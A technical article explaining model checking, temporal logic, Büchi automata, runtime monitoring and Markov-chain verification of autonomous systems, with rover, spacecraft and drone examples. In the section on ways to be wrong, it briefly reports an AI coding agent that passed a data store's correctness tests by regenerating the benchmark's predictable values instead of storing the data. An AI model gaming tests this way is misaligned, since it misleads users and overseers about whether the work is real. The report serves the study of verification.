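# Model checking and runtime verification of autonomous systems, and the difficulty of learned models

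## What it means to verify an autonomous system against a model

Verification means establishing whether a system meets a set of requirements. Model checking and runtime verification are two automatic ways to do this. In model checking, a program takes a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings, called a model, and searches every behaviour the model allows for one that breaks a requirement. In runtime verification, a program monitors a real system while it operates and checks the record of what happened against the requirements. Computer scientists developed both methods for hardware and software that engineers could describe fully before switching it on. Driverless cars, inspection drones and planetary rovers are harder to describe fully in advance, because nobody knows their surroundings completely and some of their parts learn from data.

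*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as autonomous if people tell it what to achieve and it decides how. Such a system need not be especially clever. A robot on an assembly line may work without human help, but Leahy and colleagues class it as automated because the factory controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict every decision it makes.

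A failed test shows that an autonomous system violates a requirement, but no finite number of passed tests proves that the system always meets it, as Sifakis, one of the inventors of model checking, points out in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026). Testers of ordinary software can at least measure coverage, such as the share of a program's branches that their tests exercise. Sifakis finds no useful equivalent for a driverless car, whose tests would have to span every kind of junction and, for each junction, the positions and speeds of the surrounding traffic and the weather. In simulation experiments that he cites, driving systems that coped with a difficult scenario sometimes failed in a simpler version of it, which undermines the common practice of testing the hardest situations and assuming that the easier ones will go well.

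Demonstrating a low failure rate through testing also takes many hours of operation. Leahy and colleagues give the example of requiring a vehicle to have fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. If accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, a fleet needs about three million accident-free hours before its operators can claim with 95% confidence that it meets this requirement. A large fleet can log that many, but only by running an unverified system among the public. Sifakis puts the failure rate that safety-critical systems must meet at around one in a hundred million hours, which by the same calculation would require about 300 million failure-free hours.

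### States, transitions and a rover

A model replaces the open-ended world with something a computer can search. A state is a snapshot of everything the model tracks, and a transition is a permitted step from one state to the next. *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, a set of slides on the 1977 paper that brought this style of reasoning into computer science, represents a system as a triple (S, R, s₀), where S is the set of states, R is a relation that pairs each state with its possible successors, and s₀ is the initial state.

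For example, a rover might have to drive ten legs in sequence to reach a goal. Each attempt at a leg has three possible outcomes: the rover advances to the next waypoint, makes no progress, or gets permanently stuck. The model needs twelve states, which are waypoints 0 to 10, with waypoint 10 as the goal, and "stuck". Waypoints 0 to 9 have three outgoing transitions each, while the goal and "stuck" each have one transition back to themselves, making 32 in all. The transitions show which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are.

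Sifakis separates the actions that a system chooses from the events that its environment imposes on it, and the rover's model has the same two parts. The system's part is a single rule, which is to attempt the next leg at any waypoint short of the goal. The environment's part, called the environment model, lists the three outcomes that the ground can produce when the rover attempts a leg.

A behaviour of the model is an endless sequence of states that follows its transitions. A trace is the finite record of what one actual rover did, such as 0, 1, 1, 2. A trace may not match the beginning of any behaviour of the model, and much of the subject deals with such mismatches.

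### Requirements on sequences of states

A specification is a requirement precise enough for a program to check. "The rover should drive sensibly" is not one; "the rover never enters the state 'stuck'" is. For requirements that concern the order of events, Pnueli (1977) proposed a temporal logic, a language of formulas that are true or false of whole sequences of states. According to *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991), the original had a single temporal operator, "forever", and later logics added "next", "until" and others. ("Eventually" comes free: something eventually happens exactly when its absence does not last forever.)

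The version now commonly used is linear temporal logic (LTL), and four of its operators are enough here. "Always p" holds of a sequence if p is true in every state, and "eventually p" holds if p is true in at least one. "Next p" holds if p is true one step later. "p until q" holds if q is true in some state and p is true in every state before it.

| Formula | Meaning for the rover | True of every behaviour of the model? |
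|---|---|---|
| always (not stuck) | The rover never gets stuck. | No: 0, stuck, stuck, … |
| eventually goal | The rover reaches waypoint 10. | No: 0, 0, 0, … |
| (not stuck) until goal | The rover reaches waypoint 10 and is never stuck on the way. | No: 0, 0, 0, … |
| always (stuck implies next stuck) | A stuck rover stays stuck. | Yes |

"Always (not stuck)" is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. "Eventually goal" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) gives students the formal definitions, which are stated in terms of the finite beginnings of a sequence. If a sequence violates a safety property, some finite beginning of it already contains the violation, and no continuation can repair it. With a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the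 property. A rover that has failed at the first leg a thousand times has therefore not yet violated "eventually goal". Adding a deadline, as in "reach the goal within forty attempts", makes the requirement a safety property, because forty attempts without arrival violate it permanently.

Many practical requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "(not stuck) until goal" requires that the system not get stuck before it arrives, which is safety, and that it does arrive, which is liveness. Every LTL formula can be split this way, which is useful because the two parts need different proofs. One proves safety by finding a condition that every transition preserves, and liveness by finding a quantity, such as the number of legs remaining, that keeps shrinking but cannot do so forever.

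### The form of the guarantee

The rover's model satisfies neither of the requirements that its owners care about most, "always (not stuck)" and "eventually goal". If a survey of the route convinces the engineers that no leg can trap the rover, they can delete the ten transitions that lead from waypoints into "stuck". Every behaviour that starts at waypoint 0 then satisfies "always (not stuck)". "Eventually goal" still fails, because the model allows the rover to spin its wheels at waypoint 0 forever. To guarantee that the rover reaches the goal, the engineers must also assume that it completes each leg after a finite number of attempts.

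What they have proved is a conditional: if the model covers the real rover and the real ground, then the property holds. Every guarantee in this field has that form. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, write it as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, spell out the pieces for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that sense and control physical processes. Let m be the model and x the material that engineers used in building or checking it, such as training data; let w be the real system and e the conditions it meets. Then

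(m, x satisfy Ĝ) and (w, e, m, x satisfy A) ⟹ (w, e satisfy G).

Ĝ is the guarantee about the model, which a computer can prove, and G is the corresponding claim about the world. The assumption A links them. It involves all four pieces because it concerns how well the model and the data match reality. If A is false, G may still be true, but the proof gives no reason to believe it.

Conventional software has assumptions too, but they are easier to pin down. Russell and colleagues observe that engineers judge an ordinary program against a known machine that does not change. The designers of a robot or other AI system have at best partial knowledge of the surroundings it will work in. One weaker goal they consider is to verify only that the system acts correctly given what it knows, which avoids modelling the real environment. Another option is to let the system learn what is missing after deployment,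 but that makes verification even harder.

Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Of the labels they gave to the assumptions, 53.8% concerned the model: its abstractions, its fidelity, or the neural networks within it. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, although a vehicle that misses an obstacle can crash even if its controller is sound. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some perception assumptions may be implicit in broader modelling assumptions, but an engineer can't test an assumption until it has been identified and stated.

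### Three ways to be wrong

A system with a valid proof can still do harm if its specification is wrong. Russell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can do so by emptying its dirt container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt repeatedly. The rover has a milder version of this problem, because "eventually goal" permits ten thousand attempts at one leg and the formula has no term for battery charge. No proof can remove this risk, because what people want has no separate formal definition to check the formula against.

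The model of the system can be wrong. The rover's model is accurate only if the rover correctly identifies which waypoint it has reached, so an error in its position estimate breaks the model even on perfect ground. Machines also come to differ from their models as brakes wear and software is updated. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robotic arm for grasping space debris whose requirements seemed to hold in simulation until experiments on a physical testbed revealed hardware limits.

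The model of the environment can also be wrong. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) uses the incident to argue that a correctness proof would not have helped, since the designers had not foreseen the reflection and a proof relates a program only to its model. Smith wrote that there was no theory of the relation between the model and the world. Similarly, the rover might slide down a slope from waypoint 5 back to waypoint 4. The model has no such transition, so one could validly prove from it that the rover never returns to an earlier waypoint, even though the real rover can.

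*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses slightly different categories. It calls the distance between requirements and intentions the requirement gap, and groups everything that the model omits or misdescribes into one model gap. For robots, it is useful to treat the machine and its surroundings separately, since engineers can measure and redesign the machine but mostly have to accept the terrain as it is. One failure can involve several errors. In a case the paper reports, an AI coding agent asked to speed up a data store achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that the store must keep what its clients supply, and the test data did not resemble real data.

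*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three server programs with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network, where the code did not behave as the proof assumed. One server crashed because its developers had assumed that a single operating system call would return a client's whole message. Two bugs were in specifications and three in the verification tools. After more than eight months of searching, the team had found none in the verified protocols themselves. The errors were all in what surrounded the protocols, even though these programs ran on ordinary computers, which are about the closest thing there is to the known machine of Russell and colleagues.

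The small share of specification errors probably does not carry over to robots. Fonseca and colleagues counted bugs in three research prototypes with unusually precise requirements (roughly, that several copies of some data should look consistent to their users), and nobody has a comparably precise statement of good driving. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in software-controlled systems, traces virtually all such accidents to unsafe requirements, although she was not counting bugs.

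Leahy and colleagues name uncertainty and context as two sources of difficulty in verifying autonomous systems. Uncertainty, in their account, is mainly missing knowledge, including "unknown unknowns" that no designer anticipated. It mostly threatens the accuracy of the environment model, and it is worst where a system works somewhere its designers did not have in mind, where the surroundings change over time, or where the system itself changes them. Context covers the legal, ethical and social circumstances of a decision, and it makes the specification harder to write. Designers used to deal with such matters before deployment and outside verification. Once the machine makes the decisions, somebody has to turn these matters into requirements on its behaviour, and what counts as right varies with the situation.

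### Checking a model and watching a system

Model checking takes place before deployment and covers all the behaviours of a model, so it finds rare sequences within the model that testers would never have tried. Farrell and colleagues describe how researchers used it to check the decision rules of the Care-O-bot, a domestic assistant in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Runtime verification takes place during operation and covers only the behaviour that is actually happening. Farrell and colleagues also describe a simulated warehouse in which a monitor, the program that reads the trace and gives the verdict, checked that an overhead robot kept its distance from a human worker.

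A model checker finds at once that the rover might sit at waypoint 0 forever, which no monitor could observe in full. But it will never find the slide from waypoint 5 to waypoint 4, because the model has no such step, while a monitor that receives correct positions detects the slide as soon as it happens. This is why FMAS (2026), a workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems, lists runtime verification among the ways to deal with the "reality gap" between models and the world. A monitor can also check whether the model itself matches the system's behavior. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) notes that formal verification traditionally assumes a faithful model, and proposes measuring how well the model matches reality during operation.

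A deployed system needs a way to respond to faults as well as detect them. A monitor can establish that a car's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as required, but Leahy and colleagues point out that it cannot decide whether the car should brake earlier, keep to less hazardous conditions or stop altogether. Designers have to supply that fallback and verify it separately. Leahy and colleagues also call for methods to distinguish a system that has left the conditions it was built for from one whose model misdescribes those conditions. Ordinary monitors do not provide such methods.

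## How model checking shows that states are avoided or goals reached

A model checker can decide whether "always (not stuck)" holds by exploring the rover's model outwards from waypoint 0. The program keeps a set of visited states and a queue of states whose successors it has yet to examine. At the start, both contain only the initial state. The program repeatedly takes a state from the queue, works out its successors, and adds any unvisited ones to both the set and the queue, recording which state each came from. If a new state is bad, the program follows these records back to the start and prints the path. That path is a counterexample, a behaviour of the model that breaks the requirement. If the queue runs empty first, no bad state is reachable and the property holds. The search must end because the model has finitely many states and each enters the queue at most once.

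For the rover, the search ends after examining one state. The successors of waypoint 0 are waypoint 0, waypoint 1 and "stuck", so the program returns the counterexample "0, stuck". After the engineers delete the ten transitions into "stuck", the same search visits all eleven waypoints, follows 21 transitions and finds no bad state.

Pnueli's paper, *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, gave rules for proving such properties by hand. Clarke and Emerson replaced the manual proof with an algorithm in *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (1981), and ran a first version on a DEC 11/70 computer at Harvard. According to *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), Queille and Sifakis independently proposed essentially the same method in France. The early programs reported only whether a property held. Michael Browne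 added counterexamples in 1984, and Clarke thinks it impossible to overestimate their importance because they show engineers where the error is.

Clarke and Emerson used a branching-time logic, which can distinguish a goal that is possible from one that is inevitable. Their algorithm calculates both by working backwards. To find the states from which the rover can reach the goal, the program starts with the set {goal} and keeps adding every state that has at least one successor in the set. It adds waypoint 9, then waypoint 8, and after ten rounds the set contains every waypoint. To find the states from which the rover must reach the goal, the program starts again from {goal} but adds a state only if all its successors are in the set. It can't add waypoint 9, because the rover might stay there or get stuck, so the set never grows. The rover can therefore reach the goal from every waypoint,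 but is certain to reach it only if it is already there.

### Searching for an endless counterexample

The backward calculation shows that "eventually goal" fails, but LTL can express much more complicated requirements, including many that only an endless behaviour can break. Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*, showed that all of them can be handled in the same way, by converting the temporal formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the behaviours satisfying it.

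The automaton is a Büchi automaton, named after the logician. It has a finite set of states, some initial and some accepting, and moves between them as it reads an endless sequence of inputs. Here the inputs are the facts that hold in successive states of the model. An endless run has no last state to decide acceptance, so the automaton accepts a sequence if at least one of its possible runs on that sequence visits an accepting state infinitely often. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, pictures a green light that is on whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. A run is accepting if the light comes on infinitely many times. In symbols, a run r is accepting when lim(r) ∩ F is not empty, where lim(r) is the set of states that occur infinitely often in r and F is the set of accepting states.

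To check "eventually goal", the program negates it, which gives "always (not goal)". The automaton for the negation has a single state, which is accepting, and a single transition back to itself, which it can take only on reading "not goal". The program then forms the product of this automaton and the rover's model. Each state of the product pairs a model state with an automaton state, and each step moves both. The automaton has no transition for the goal, so the product excludes the goal state and eleven pairs remain.

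In every behaviour the product accepts, the rover never reaches the goal. Since the product has finitely many states, an endless run must revisit some of them, so an accepted behaviour exists exactly when some reachable accepting state lies on a cycle. The rover's product has eleven such cycles. Ten are loops at waypoints 0 to 9, where the rover retries the same leg forever, and the other is the loop at "stuck". The program reports a counterexample as a finite path followed by a loop, such as "0, then stuck forever". If it finds no accepting cycle, the property holds.

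Negating the requirement's formula before building a Büchi automaton adds only one symbol to the formula. The alternative is to build an automaton for the requirement itself and then complement it, so that it accepts the behaviours it previously rejected. According to Vardi, even the best constructions for this can turn n states into a number exponential in n log n.

Some requirements need an automaton with a choice of moves. Suppose the controller must eventually receive a report of every fault. This requirement is violated if some fault occurs and the controller receives no reports from then on. An automaton that detects violations can wait in a non-accepting state and, at any fault, either keep waiting or move to an accepting state, where it can remain only while the controller receives no reports. The sequence so far doesn't determine which fault will go unreported, so the automaton accepts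 if any of the available choices would work. Vardi proves that no Büchi automaton without such choices can recognise the sequences in which a given event happens only finitely often.

The time an LTL check takes grows linearly with the size of the model but exponentially with the length of the formula. Clarke and colleagues consider this tolerable because formulas are usually short and models are usually very large.

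### Ruling out endless bad luck

The property "eventually goal" can fail in two ways. A rover can get stuck, which is a real accident. It can also retry the first leg forever, but that run arises because the model has no probabilities, and many engineers would want to exclude it.

A fairness assumption can rule out the loops in which the rover retries forever. Pnueli needed such an assumption for concurrent programs, in which several tasks take turns to run. Unless the scheduler eventually gives every ready task a turn, nobody can prove that any particular task finishes. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, adapted the model-checking algorithm to handle fairness assumptions. For the rover, the assumption is that it does not remain at any of waypoints 0 to 9 forever, or "not (eventually always at waypoint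 i)" for each i. The model checker then ignores every cycle that breaks the assumption, which eliminates the ten retrying loops but leaves the loop at "stuck", because a stuck rover is no longer at a waypoint.

| Rover's model | always (not stuck) | eventually goal |
|---|---|---|
| As first built | Fails: 0, stuck | Fails: stuck forever, or retrying forever |
| With fairness | Fails: 0, stuck | Fails: stuck forever |
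| Without transitions into "stuck" | Holds | Fails: retrying forever |
| With fairness and without those transitions | Holds | Holds |

Fairness is an assumption about the ground, and it would be false if a boulder blocked one of the legs. It also doesn't limit the number of attempts, so "reach the goal within forty attempts" fails even in the last row of the table. A rover that completes the first leg only on its fiftieth attempt still satisfies the fairness assumption. Calculating how likely the rover is to arrive in time requires a model with probabilities.

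### Too many states

The rover's model has twelve states because it records only the rover's position. Each yes/no variable that engineers add can double the number of states, so n variables can multiply it by up to 2ⁿ. With 20 variables for whether various components are working, the rover could have 12 × 2²⁰ states, or about 12.6 million. Adding rovers also increases the number, because every combination of their positions is a separate state. Five rovers have 12⁵, or 248,832, and ten have about 62 billion. This growth is called state explosion. In their 2009 lecture, Clarke and colleagues said that a program that lists states one at a time could comfortably handle about a million. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method avoids the problem in every case, so the remedies all depend on some regularity in the system.

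Symbolic model checking represents a set of states by a formula instead of a list. For example, the formula "the first component has failed" uses a single variable to describe half the states of the enlarged rover model. In 1987 Ken McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, realised that binary decision diagrams, a compact way to represent yes/no formulas, would let the search process whole sets at once. Researchers could soon check some systems with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements raised this to more than 10¹²⁰. These figures reflect the regularity of circuits more than a general limit on the size of system that can be checked. The size of a diagram depends heavily on the order of its variables, and for some formulas, including the one for the middle output bit of a circuit that multiplies two numbers, every order gives an exponentially large diagram.

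Bounded model checking looks only for counterexamples up to a chosen length k. If I describes the initial states, R the transitions and P the goal, a counterexample to "eventually P" is a solution to three conditions at once:

- I(v₀) ∧ R(v₀, v₁) ∧ … ∧ R(vₖ₋₁, vₖ), so the states form a path from the start;
- R(vₖ, v₀) ∨ … ∨ R(vₖ, vₖ), so the last state leads back to some state on the path;
- ¬P(v₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬P(vₖ), so the path never reaches the goal.

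A general-purpose solver for logical formulas can then look for values of v₀ to vₖ that make the formula true. The rover's formula has a solution at k = 1, with both states equal to waypoint 0. Clarke and colleagues report a much larger example, in which a circuit with 9,510 memory elements produced a formula with four million variables, and the solver found the shortest bug, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. If the solver finds no solution, a longer counterexample may still exist. A search of the rover's model that stopped after nine steps would find no route to the goal, although there is one of ten steps. A bounded search proves that a property holds only if k is large enough to cover every possible counterexample, and the k required is often hard to work out.

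Partial-order reduction can shorten the search when parts of a system act independently. If two rovers on separate routes each complete a leg, the result is the same whichever finishes first, so for many requirements the model checker needs to explore only one order. With ten independent events, it can explore one order instead of more than 3.6 million.

Abstraction replaces the model with a smaller one by merging states. The smaller model must have a transition wherever the original had one between the corresponding states, so it allows everything the original allows and possibly more. A requirement that holds for all behaviours of the small model therefore holds for the original too, but a counterexample found in the small model may not be possible in the original. Suppose the engineers delete the transitions into "stuck" and merge waypoints 0 to 9 into "en route". The small model correctly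 shows that the rover never gets stuck. However, it also allows the rover to reach the goal in one attempt, because waypoint 9 leads there directly. Replaying this supposed counterexample from waypoint 0 in the original model shows that it can't happen. The program can then separate waypoint 9 from the others and check again, and the new model shows that the journey takes at least two attempts. Many software model checkers automate this cycle of checking, replaying and splitting.

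### NASA's Remote Agent

An early spacecraft study used a much less formal abstraction. Remote Agent was an AI controller that NASA tested on the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. One part made plans, another diagnosed faults, and an executive carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. In April and May 1997, a team at NASA's Ames Research Center examined part of the executive with the SPIN model checker. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes that work and what happened afterwards.

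The executive had to stop tasks from interfering with each other, for instance when one needed a camera on and another needed it off. Each task therefore locked any condition it depended on. A background program, the daemon, compared the table of locks with a database of actual conditions on board. The team rewrote about 3,000 lines of the executive's code as a 500-line model, leaving out nearly everything that did not affect the lock table and allowing only a few tasks. They then checked that a task releases all its locks before it ends and that, whenever a locked condition stops holding, the tasks relying on it are eventually notified.

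SPIN took between half a second and 20 seconds per model and explored up to 200,000 states. Building the models took about twelve person-weeks. The work uncovered five errors. Four broke the requirements, and the fifth was a harmless inefficiency. Remote Agent's programmers said they would probably not have found the errors otherwise.

One of the four was a timing error. Before going to sleep, the daemon checked some counters to see whether any events had arrived while it was busy. If none had, it slept until the next event. But an event could arrive after the check and before the daemon fell asleep. The signal then came too early to wake the daemon, which missed the problem it was supposed to catch. The team recommended making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing could interrupt.

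Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. By seven the next morning it had achieved 70% of its objectives, but its executive had stopped because of a deadlock, in which two tasks were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. The cause was the same pattern of error in a different part of the executive, where an event arrived between a check and a wait. More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had never triggered the deadlock. The flight team diagnosed the problem that day and completed the remaining objectives that Friday with a shorter scenario. They also wrote a fix, but mission managers chose not to send it because it had been tested little and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

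The 1997 SPIN study could not have caught the error, because programmers wrote the faulty code after it ended. The study was also a trial of the method, without the mandate or resources to cover the whole executive. When the Ames researchers heard about the failure, they gave themselves a weekend to find the error without help from the flight team. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group, which did not know where the first suspected the bug to be, modelled those lines in Java. By Sunday morning, they had found the deadlock with Java PathFinder, a new tool that translated Java for SPIN.

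This was an easier test than searching the whole program, because the researchers knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion about timing. In the original study, every error found in the model was also an error in the real code, but Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that their informal simplifications may have hidden others. Conventional testing had found between 100 and 200 bugs in Remote Agent over 18 months. The argument for model checking was that it could find bugs that depended on rare timing.

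### A drone in every permitted environment

A model can cover every order in which tasks might run. A drone's surroundings are harder to cover because they differ between flights, and proving a mission safe on one map gives little assurance about another. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) treats the map as an unknown and uses bounded model checking to search for any map, within stated limits, on which a fixed flight policy would fail.

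The drone moves through a three-dimensional grid. Its state consists of a mode, such as take-off, normal flight or obstacle avoidance, together with its position and battery level. In normal flight it takes the step that brings it closest to its destination. If an obstacle is in the way it climbs by one cell, and if a no-fly zone is in the way it moves sideways. A map, written θ, fixes the corners and heights of the obstacles, the corners of the no-fly zones and an altitude limit. The mission requirement Φ combines safety (never enter an obstacle or a no-fly zone, exceed the altitude limit or run out of battery) with arrival: the drone must land at its destination within K steps. Ain and colleagues give the solver Z3 the query

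∃θ ∃X₀, …, X_K: Run(X₀, …, X_K, θ) ∧ ¬Φ(X₀, …, X_K, θ).

A solution is a map and a flight over it that breaks the requirement. If Z3 proves that no solution exists, the policy meets the requirement on every map within the limits.

The experiments used grids of 25 to 125 cells along each side, with one to four obstacles and one to four no-fly zones. "Safe" queries confined the obstacles and zones to areas away from the drone's usual route, while "risky" queries placed them on or near it. None of the safe queries found a failure, and all but a handful finished within the ten-minute limit. On the three larger grids, all 10,766 risky queries produced a counterexample. The paper gives no comparable totals for the two smaller grids, where the risky runs ended early. On the largest grid, the slowest safe query took 16.4 seconds and the slowest risky one about three. In one case, the solver took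 0.41 seconds to place a no-fly zone across the start of the route, and the drone flew into it.

The speed is encouraging, since each answer covers a whole range of maps that simulation could only sample. The verdicts are less informative, because the researchers chose both regions based on the route. In the worked safe example, every obstacle and zone lies at y = 38 or beyond, while the drone never goes past y = 28. A harder test would use a region where the answer was not obvious from the geometry. The paper also leaves unclear what the totals count, since it describes 16 combinations of obstacles and zones for each grid and region but reports thousands of queries.

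The model leaves out much of real flight. Obstacles do not move, there is no wind, and the program checks safety only at the grid points the drone visits, not along the path between them. The policy also takes the map as an input, so the drone always has the obstacles' exact positions, whereas a real drone has to estimate them from its sensors and may get them wrong.

### What an agent believes

Some researchers deal with that last problem by verifying decisions relative to what the system believes. They write the decision-making part as a belief-desire-intention agent, a program that stores its information about the world as beliefs, its long-term goals as desires and the goals it is currently pursuing as intentions. Explicit rules determine what it does next. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021)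 describes a model checker for such agents, Agent Java PathFinder. It builds on a later version of the NASA tool and checks the agent's actual program, which avoids the laborious and error-prone rewriting that Remote Agent required.

The running example is a cruise control agent. Separate software turns the sensor readings into four yes/no facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. One of the agent's rules lets it speed up towards the limit only if it believes that doing so is safe and that the driver is using neither pedal. Verification is done without a car, so each time the agent consults its sensors, the model checker tries all 16 combinations of the four facts. It follows each one separately and so covers every sequence of inputs the agent could receive.

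Model checking can prove that an agent driving a car never chooses to accelerate while it believes that accelerating is unsafe. More generally, according to Ferrando and colleagues, it shows that an agent "never deliberately chooses options that lead to states the agent believes to be unsafe." This is weaker than proving that the car stays safe, because an agent whose camera misses a stationary lorry may accelerate into it and still meet the proved requirement.

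The weaker claim is still useful because it lets engineers rule out errors of judgment completely and investigate errors of perception and control separately, by other means. This separation also keeps the problem manageable. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) explains that the traditional approach, which puts decisions and continuous motion into one model, scales poorly as the decisions become more complex. It proposes model checking the agent alone and then combining the result with a separate analysis of the continuous part. For the cruise control, that analysis would have to show, among other things, that the car slows down quickly enough when the agent issues a brake command.

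When a model checker tries every combination of inputs, each new yes/no fact doubles the number of branches at every consultation. Engineers can reduce the number by assuming that some combinations never occur. For example, if they assume that no driver presses both pedals at once, 12 of the 16 combinations remain. The proof then doesn't cover a driver who does press both, so Ferrando and colleagues also check such assumptions while the system is running.

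## Calculating the probability of reaching a goal

Suppose the engineers add probabilities to the rover's model, so that each attempt at a leg takes the rover to the next waypoint with probability 0.90, makes no progress with probability 0.08 and leaves it permanently stuck with probability 0.02. Probabilistic model checking can then calculate how likely the rover is to reach the goal by solving equations over the states of the model.

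### Markov chains and decision processes

With these numbers, the rover's model is a discrete-time Markov chain, which consists of a finite set of states S, an initial state s₀, and a function P, where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step. The probabilities leaving each state add up to 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state. If the rover bends a wheel on the third leg and struggles from then on, the assumption fails unless the engineers include the wheel's condition in the state.

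A continuous-time Markov chain has rates instead of probabilities, so it can also represent how long things take. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition. Let R(s, s′) be the rate of moving from s to s′, and E(s) the sum of the rates out of s. The system leaves s within time t with probability 1 − e^(−E(s)·t), and its next state is s′ with probability R(s, s′)/E(s). Suppose the rover completes legs at a rate of 4.5 an hour and gets stuck at a rate of 0.1 an hour. There is a 90% chance that it does one or the other within half an hour, and whenever that happens, the probability that it has completed the leg is 4.5/4.6, or 0.978. The model needs no separate outcome for "no progress", because it represents this as time spent at a waypoint.

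A Markov decision process (MDP) lets the system choose among the available actions in each state, and δ(s, a)(s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid of six cells. From one cell the robot can head east or south-east. Heading east succeeds with probability 0.6 and leaves the robot where it is with probability 0.4. A policy is a rule that selects the robot's action in every situation. Fixing a policy removes the choices and turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

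The choices in an MDP can represent the behavior of the environment as well as the system. The manual of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, also recommends MDPs for modeling an unknown environment. Engineers who cannot estimate the probability that a pedestrian will step into the road can model the pedestrian's action as a choice and calculate the worst case.

### The equations

Let T be the set of target states and x(s) the probability of eventually reaching T from state s. In a discrete-time Markov chain, these probabilities satisfy:

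- x(s) = 1 if s is in T;
- x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to T;
- x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′) for every other state, where the sum runs over all successors s′.

For waypoint 9, the last before the goal, this gives x(9) = 0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × x(9) + 0.02 × 0, so x(9) = 0.90/0.92, or 0.978. The rover tries again after an attempt without progress, so only the relative probabilities of success and failure matter. The rover has the same probability of completing each of the ten legs, so its probability of completing all of them is (0.90/0.92)¹⁰, or 0.80.

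States with no path to T need their own line because the general equation for "stuck" would be x(stuck) = x(stuck), which any number satisfies. A model checker finds these states beforehand with the kind of backward search that Clarke and Emerson used. The fairness assumption is no longer needed. The rover can still retry a leg forever, but the probability of n fruitless attempts in a row is 0.08ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

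In an MDP the answer depends on the policy, so engineers usually ask for the best or worst case over all policies. For the highest probability, the general equation becomes

x(s) = max over actions a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · x(s′),

and for the lowest, "min" replaces "max". States from which some policy can avoid the target forever have a lowest probability of 0, and the program again finds them by searching the graph.

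### Value iteration

The rover's equations are easy to solve by hand, but a model with millions of states and several actions in each needs a systematic method, usually value iteration. The program starts by giving every target state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. In each round, for every non-target state and each action available there, it calculates the average of the successors' current values, weighted by their probabilities. It then gives the state the largest of these averages, or the smallest if it is calculating a minimum. A Markov chain has only one action per state, so each state has only one average.

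In the rover's first round, only waypoint 9's value changes, from 0 to 0.90. In the second, it rises to 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.972, and waypoint 8's value rises from 0 to 0.81. Each round gives one more waypoint a nonzero value, reaching waypoint 0 in the tenth.

| Rounds completed | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at waypoint 0 | 0 | 0.349 | 0.628 | 0.750 | 0.790 | 0.800 | 0.802 |

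After n rounds, the value at a state is the probability of reaching the target within n steps, so the method also handles deadlines. The rover has a 75% chance of arriving within twelve attempts and an 80.3% chance within forty, the deadline set earlier. The second figure is the same to many decimal places as the chance with no deadline, so nearly all the remaining risk is that the rover gets stuck.

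Suppose the rover can choose between driving normally, with the probabilities above, and driving carefully, in which case each attempt advances with probability 0.50, makes no progress with probability 0.495 and gets stuck with probability 0.005. At waypoint 9, normal driving gives the higher probability of reaching the goal in the first round (0.90 against 0.50) and the second (0.972 against 0.946). Careful driving gives the higher probability in the third round (0.981 against 0.978) and in every later one. The rover should therefore drive normally there if it has one or two attempts left, and carefully if it has more. Without a deadline, the probability of reaching the goal from waypoint 0 is highest, at 0.905, if the rover always drives carefully, and lowest, at 0.803, if it always drives normally.

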